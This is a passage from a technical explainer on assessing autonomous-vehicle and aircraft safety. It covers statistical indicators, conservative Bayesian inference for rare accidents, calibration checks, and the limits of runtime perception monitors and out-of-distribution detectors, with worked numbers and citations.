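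| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 pedestrians and missed 17. The 25% estimate adds one notional success and one notional failure to these counts. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 10% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the average. If the 22 cases are independent, a detector that found 65% of pedestrians in fog would do this badly in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples. Some of the pedestrians may have been in the same image, which would weaken this evidence.

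The pooled figure could not have revealed the problem, because even if the detector had missed all 22 pedestrians, the overall share would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. No threshold on a fleet-wide indicator can detect a change that small. More data from the same mix of conditions would not help, because the foggy cases would remain a tiny fraction of the total.

A fleet-wide indicator can also change when the detector has not. If the fleet switched from clear days to an equal mix of clear days and rainy nights, the expected share would fall from 65% to about 62%. If the fleet then drove less at night, the indicator would rise again without any repair. A fleet-wide indicator therefore needs a record of the driving conditions behind it, and claims about dangerous conditions need separate indicators. Where there are too few data for a useful estimate, as in the fog, the operator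 can collect more or keep the vehicles out of those conditions.

*CUBICS* can also combine the separate estimates into one, weighted by how often each situation occurs. This gives the same 65% for pedestrians but about 21 times as much uncertainty as simple pooling, though that is still only 0.17%. The warning about fog appears only in the separate estimates, so a manager who sees just the combined figure will miss it.

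Separate estimates depend on correct labels. If 1% of the clear daytime cases were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the 25% would become about 51%. When the conditions are uncertain, the method can split a result between situations. If a car estimates an 80% probability of rain, a missed pedestrian would count as 0.8 misses in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

The number of situations also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Within one situation, the method counts a missed pedestrian nearby the same as one far away, and it may not reveal a weakness in specific conditions, such as dark clothing at night. It also gives old results full weight, so they can outweigh results from new software unless the operator restarts the count.

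### Doubts about priors for rare events

Denney and Pai based their starting estimate for the barrier on 32 tests, but many safety cases start from an assumption. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, describes a fleet of NASA rovers that map their surroundings. Monitors on each rover send results to the ground control software, which calculates measures that support the safety case, such as how often a rover got its own position wrong. Two safeguards are meant to reject large position errors, and the team initially assumed that each would catch 99% of them.

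The more weight an assumed detection rate is given, the more slowly field data change the estimate. The data do not determine which weight is right. Suppose a safeguard is assumed to catch 99% of errors and then misses 2 out of 20. If the assumption counts as 100 earlier trials, the estimate falls to 97.5%. If it counts as ten, the estimate falls to 93%, and the estimated failure rate is almost three times as high as with 100.

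The problem is worse for rare accidents, because there may be no failures to correct a bad assumption. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object that engineers often choose a complete prior distribution, such as a Beta distribution, for mathematical convenience. This adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when there are few or no failures.

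Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the accident rate is at most ε". Many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any of them gives after updating on the data.

When there have been no accidents, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts all the confidence θ at the rate ε, and all the doubt 1 − θ at a rate just above the claimed limit *p*. After *n* operations without an accident, confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least:

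θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

For the taxiing aircraft, let the claimed limit be one excursion per million operations and ε be one per 100 million. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence in ε. If the true rate is only just over the limit, the chance of no excursions in 750,000 operations is 47%. If it is ε, the chance is 99%. The clean record therefore reduces the doubt from 10% to 5%.

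Zhao and colleagues apply the method to cars, with the 2013 fatality rate of American drivers as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as ε. The table shows how much operation without an accident gives 95% confidence:

| Confidence in ε beforehand | Aircraft: operations without an excursion | Cars: miles without a fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 476 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 273 million |
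| 90% | 0.75 million | 69 million |

The middle row, calculated from the same formula, almost matches the ordinary statistical test, which requires 3 million operations or 275 million miles. Strong pre-deployment evidence can thus reduce the required exposure by three-quarters, and weak evidence increases it.

The method addresses the objection that the result depends on a conveniently chosen distribution, but it does not provide a basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems. The method also cannot support a rate below ε, the value the assessor put in, however long the clean record is.

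A prior is conservative only for a particular question. The prior that gives the least confidence that a limit is met differs from the one that gives the highest expected accident rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that substituting one for the other makes the result too optimistic. Denney and Pai have not yet tried conservative inference in their framework.

### After one failure

After a single excursion, the assessor also needs a lower limit on the rate, such as one excursion in a trillion operations, because no vehicle is perfect. The worst prior then moves the 90% confidence from ε to this limit. An excursion is next to impossible at that rate, so when one happens, confidence in the claim drops almost to zero.

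To regain 95% confidence, the fleet needs about 14.6 million operations in total with only that one excursion, whereas an ordinary test that allows one excursion needs 4.7 million. If the lower limit is a thousand times smaller, the total rises to 21.5 million. An assessor who has to account for an accident must therefore justify the lower limit, which had no effect on the result before the accident.

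Missing details in operational data can make even a conservative assessment method too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can intervene when a car's plan is unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs don't record which kind of failure occurred. This omission matters only if there have been failures.

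After one failure, the number of correct decisions a monitor needs to regain the assessor's confidence can depend heavily on whether the log records the type of failure. In one calculation, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. It then needs roughly 10 billion more if the log omits the type, but about 10 trillion more if the log includes it. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor never makes that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough. The remedy for an incomplete log is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest.

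Salako and Muhammad relate this to an earlier finding by Popov that a conservative analysis which ignores a car's operating modes can be less conservative than one that includes them. A worst-case prior protects against unjustified assumptions about the failure rate, but not against errors from pooling data across different conditions, such as fog and clear daylight.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence rose with the first correct decisions but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the monitor is reliable, or that it has met only easy conditions.

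### Reusing evidence after a change

After a software update or a move to a new city, operators have to decide how much of the old record still counts. They often keep all of it or none. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate the effect of reusing part of the record for a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

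After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter driving would add little, because it cannot remove the 10% chance that the failure rate is higher in summer than in winter. The inputs are illustrative, and the team has not yet extended this framework to software updates.

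Zhao and colleagues do cover a new version, and the further driving it needs depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that support the claim in the table, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can transfer the claim without further driving. An assessor who is 99% sure needs another 19 million fatality-free miles, and one who is 80% sure needs another 170 million.

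The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. An operator that updates its software every few weeks will seldom drive that far between releases, so in addition to the fleet's accumulated mileage it needs separate evidence that each update is safe, such as verification of the parts that changed.

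## Checking that the monitors themselves work

A vehicle that misses a pedestrian has no record of the mistake, because its detector gives the same output as for an empty road. Herd and Heinemann could count missed traffic cones only because they ran their detector in a simulator. Their indicator counts a frame with no cones as good. If a car in service used its own detector's output as the list of cones present, the indicator would also count a frame as good when the detector had missed every cone in it.

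### Substitutes for ground truth

Disagreement between sensors is the quickest substitute. If a lidar detects 1,000 pedestrians and the camera misses 50 of them, the camera's miss rate appears to be 5%. But that estimate leaves out pedestrians both sensors missed. If fog hid another 100 people from both, the camera's true miss rate is 150 in 1,100, or 14%. The lidar's false detections make the estimate too high, because each one looks like a miss by the camera.

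Later frames can reveal earlier misses. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 15 m, software can estimate where that person was during the previous second and count the frames in which the detector missed them. This method cannot find pedestrians who were never detected, and it wrongly counts a miss if the person was behind a parked van at the time.

Later frames also show how long each lapse in detection lasted, which can matter more than the number of missed frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead that the tracking software drops after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. An indicator that counts single frames would treat 14 scattered misses the same as 14 consecutive ones.

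With offline labelling, annotators or a larger model go through the recordings without time pressure. A larger model trained on similar images may overlook the same people as the system being checked, and annotators make mistakes too. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a monitor for unfamiliar objects that officially flagged 5.00% of familiar ones by mistake. But 4.73 of those 5 percentage points came from errors by the object detector, such as reporting an object where there was none. The monitor was right to flag these, but they counted as false alarms. In another supposed failure, the monitor had accepted a detected bottle, but the label was probably wrong because the image clearly shows a bottle.

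Human review usually starts with the recordings in which an alarm fired. These show how many alarms were false, but they cannot reveal misses, because a miss raises no alarm. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, the monitor missed 20 violations among about 98,000 decisions without an alarm. Reviewers would have to check about 4,900 of these at random, on average, to find one miss. They can find misses faster by choosing recordings with hard braking or a complaint from the public, but only the random sample gives an unbiased miss rate, so the operator should keep the two sets separate.

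### Testing whether a probability is right

With a set of moments for which the truth is known, engineers can test whether a confidence monitor is calibrated. They group the moments by the monitor's output and compare that output with how often violations occurred. For the taxiing aircraft, with invented numbers, the result could be:

| Monitor's probability of a violation | Moments | Violations expected | Violations found | Gap |
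|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 90 (1%) | 0 points |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 108 (12%) | 2 points |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 70 (70%) | 30 points |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of moments. Here it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 30, or 0.48 percentage points. That looks excellent, but the monitor badly understates the danger when the aircraft is most likely to be off the line. One of the models for predicting lane changes in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) also had a small average error but large gaps in some ranges.

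A group with no gap overall can still contain a condition in which the monitor is wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 9,000 moments with an output of 1% were in fog, and the aircraft was beyond the limit in 30 of them. If the other 8,900 moments contained 60 violations, the group as a whole still matches the 1%, but the true probability in fog is 30%. Engineers therefore have to repeat the test for each dangerous condition, even if the monitor is accurate overall.

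Without correction, predictors of this kind are often overconfident. Mao and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the predicted probability of safety is too high when it is above 50% and too low when it is below. A correction based on ordinary driving may also fail in new conditions. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a small physical car in darkness, with a blurred camera, with biased steering and with delayed processing. The best existing method had an average calibration error of 18.4 percentage points. The paper's method reduced this to 11.6 points, mainly by lowering confidence when the images looked unusual, but an error of that size would still matter for a trigger set at 30%.

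Chance alone can also produce a gap between the predicted and observed violation rates. If the monitor had output 40% only ten times, seven or more violations would occur about 5% of the time even with perfect calibration. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, turns the comparison into a pass/fail test with a known chance of rejecting a good monitor. Running several checks on one monitor raises the chance of a false rejection, just as tracking several fleet indicators raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy is to make each check stricter about rejecting, for example by running each of ten checks at 0.5% instead of 5%.

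For safety-critical systems, Valentin also proposes rejecting monitors only for overconfidence, since excess caution is not dangerous in itself, and allowing a small tolerance, because with a very large sample the test would otherwise reject a monitor for a trivial error. A test that rejects only for overconfidence would pass a monitor that always gave a 50% chance of a violation, so the false-alarm rate needs its own limit.

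These tests treat the moments as independent, but successive camera images are not. Valentin considers the dependence usually weak enough to ignore, though taking one moment from each taxi operation is safer.

### How many hazardous cases a test needs

If a monitor misses 1% of hazardous cases, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An assessor who sees this can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1%. For the same confidence, a test that allows one miss needs 473 cases, and one that allows two needs 628. Engineers have to choose how many misses to allow before the test starts, as with tests of a fleet's accident rate. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

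The cases must be separate events. Three hundred images from one drift towards the runway edge count as little more than one case. If such a drift happened once in 1,000 taxi operations, collecting 300 in ordinary service would take about 300,000 operations. Engineers therefore must create most of the cases in simulation or on a closed course, and the result applies only to the mix of conditions they chose.

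A claim about fog needs 300 cases in fog. The driving images in *CUBICS* included 22 pedestrians in fog at dawn or dusk. Even if the detector had found all 22, the result would have ruled out only miss rates above about 13%. The images included only one case of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it.

### Whether detectors of unfamiliar input catch the errors that matter

Many runtime monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data, on the assumption that a network makes most of its errors there. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using 27 sets of such images and two kinds of network. Even in the easiest case, where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because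 the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images instead had altered brightness or blur.

It is also unclear which images count as "unfamiliar". In one example, increasing the brightness of images lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, and Guérin and colleagues point out that nobody can say objectively whether such images are unfamiliar.

Recent tests used real detectors instead of a perfect one, and most of the results are worse. The scores below are on the same scale as those for Ruchkin and colleagues' monitors, where guessing scores 0.5:

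| Failure to predict | Detectors of unfamiliar input | Best monitor trained on known failures |
|---|---|---|
| An object detector misses at least one person | 0.53–0.54 | 0.93 |
| A map of nearby lanes is off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.64–0.73 | 0.83 |
| A planned path is more than 2 m from the human driver's on average, or adds a collision | 0.50–0.53 | 0.90 |

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests a monitor for cases where an object detector misses people. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and it was trained on images in which the detector had missed someone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Using detectors of unfamiliar input instead raised the share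 only to between 65.1% and 65.5%.

The advantage was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the monitor raised the share of people detected in accepted images from 66% to 71% and the best detector of unfamiliar input reached 68%. Even with the monitor, more than a quarter of the people in those images were missed. A monitor trained on known failures also needs many examples of them, so it is harder to build for a component that rarely fails.

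The other two rows come from *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026). Its best monitors did not use the network's internal values. For the planned path, the best monitor used only the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the path itself, and adding internal values did not clearly improve it. Anyone who proposes a complicated monitor should therefore first compare it with a simple one.

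Advani and colleagues also found that a monitor can score well overall and still be useless. In one test, monitors had to predict when the planned path would differ by more than 10 degrees in direction from the human driver's. The best monitors scored about 0.92 overall but close to 0.5 on sharp curves, where most of these failures occurred. They had mainly learned to recognise turns, and the driving command alone scored 0.80. The team compared the plans with recordings and did not let the planner drive, so some of the "failures" may have been harmless differences.

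Aviation results are also weak. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in landing images. The first compared the aircraft's position and angles with the approved approach, the second looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges, and the third checked the network's internal values. The network made an error in 20% of the 2,212 images. Together the monitors caught about half of the errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all images.

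The monitors caught only slightly more errors than chance would. They rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The monitor of image properties was hardly better than chance on its own, since 21% of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 20% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

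Detectors of unfamiliar input can show that a vehicle has left the conditions it was approved for, or that those conditions are changing across the fleet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats them as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the context, the flow of data, and the network's speed and conclusions. But on the evidence so far, a safety case should not rely on these detectors to catch perception errors in ordinary conditions.

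### When the monitor fails with the component

Fog that hides a runway from a camera can also disable a monitor that depends on the same images. Dario and colleagues measured this by adding fog, blur and noise to their test images. These are the results for the strongest version of each, calculated from their figures:

| Images | Images with an error | Errors caught by the monitor of image properties | Errors caught by the monitor of internal values |
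|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fog | 29% | 96% | 27% |
| Blur | 62% | 100% | 21% |
| Noise | 82% | 100% | 6% |

The monitor of internal values reads them from the network's last layer, so anything that corrupts the network's output can also corrupt those values. Strong noise quadrupled the network's error rate, but this monitor rejected only 13% of the noisy images, compared with 11% of unaltered ones. Rejecting 13% of the noisy images at random would have caught more than twice as many errors.

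The monitor of image properties caught nearly all the errors because it rejected 95% of the foggy images and every blurred or noisy one. It suits a vehicle that should not operate in such conditions, but would be a poor choice for one approved to operate in light fog, where it caught 37% of the errors and needlessly rejected 31% of the images.

Both of these monitors could miss a camera that keeps sending the same clear picture. Detecting that fault requires other information, such as image time stamps or wheel data showing that the vehicle has moved. Mao, Wu and colleagues found that their image-based score detected most steering and delay faults, but only after the fault had pushed the car far enough off course for the view to look unusual. Checking the steering commands gives a more direct signal.

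Multiplying the monitor's overall miss rate by the component's error rate can greatly understate the chance that both fail, just as multiplying the failure rates of two barriers can. Engineers should apply each fault to the component and the monitor together and measure the share of the component's errors that the monitor misses.

### An argument about the indicators

Even accurate indicators are of little use if nobody analyses the violations. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* sets out what an operator has to show before relying on SPIs to keep a safety case valid. Its argument has three parts: the indicators are sufficient, staff collect and analyse violations in time, and the responses are adequate. The paper then raises 11 challenges to these claims, such as that a response could come too late to prevent harm. To detect when a challenge has come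 true, it proposes eight *meta-SPIs*, which are indicators about the indicators:

| Part of the argument | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| The indicators are sufficient | Harm occurs although no lower-level indicator gave a warning |
| | A high-level indicator is violated although no lower-level one was |
| Staff collect and analyse violations | The same indicator is violated again before staff have analysed the last violation |
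| | Staff cannot find the cause of a violation |
| | Violations continue, and the collected data do not explain them |
| The responses are adequate | The same violation recurs after a repair |
| | Serious violations still come as a surprise after staff have revised the indicators |
| | Violations continue after the operator has restricted the service |

If violations arrive faster than staff can analyse them, the paper calls for immediate contingency measures, since nobody yet knows how serious the backlog is. If violations continue under a restriction, the operator must tighten it at once and may have to ground the fleet. Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses after the company's software fix, and events like these should trigger the sign about repairs, whether the old fault or a new one caused them.

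The paper presents the eight meta-SPIs as a starting point and leaves their validation to future work. It gives them no thresholds, although repeated violations can be due to chance. Denney and Pai's trigger for perception failover, for example, fires almost half the time when the barrier has not changed, so one more violation after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair had failed. The meta-SPIs also depend on the basic counts. If the software that records missed pedestrians stops working, every lower-level indicator will look good until something serious happens. An operator can test for this by regularly feeding in recordings with known misses and checking that each miss is counted.

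### Ignored alarms and loosened thresholds

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of people to stop responding to alarms when most of them are false. In the earlier example, staff would receive 25 false alarms for every real one. If they dismissed half of all alarms without looking, they would act on only 40% of violations, even with a monitor that catches 80%. Zimmermann and colleagues try to reduce the problem by training their monitor to ignore unusual images that do not affect the detection of people.

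Each false alarm takes up time and gives staff a reason to loosen the threshold, whereas a miss usually leaves no record that would justify tightening it. For example, raising the limit for perception failover would produce fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement. Staff could not tell from the alarm log that the trigger had become much less likely to detect a weakened barrier.

Some thresholds need loosening, because a trigger doesn't protect anyone if staff ignore it. Before loosening a threshold, engineers should replay recorded hazardous cases and calculate how many more the new threshold would miss. Someone outside the team that handles the alarms should approve the change, and the safety case should record the reason and the new miss rate.

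### Checks an assessor can apply

- Choose several recordings with known errors and find out whether the indicator counted each one.
- Ask where the ground truth comes from and which errors it could share with the component under test.
- Ask how many misses reviewers found in a random sample of moments without an alarm.
- Compare predicted with actual frequencies separately for each dangerous condition, and look at the number of cases behind each comparison.
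- Count separate hazardous events, not images. Fewer than about 300 without a miss cannot support a claimed miss rate below 1%.
- Compare the monitor with a very simple one and with random rejection of the same number of inputs.
- Apply the same fog, noise and frozen image to the component and its monitor, and count the errors that get past both.
- Find out how long violations wait for analysis and how many alarms staff closed without investigating.
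- Read the history of each threshold, including who changed it, why, and what the change did to the miss rate.
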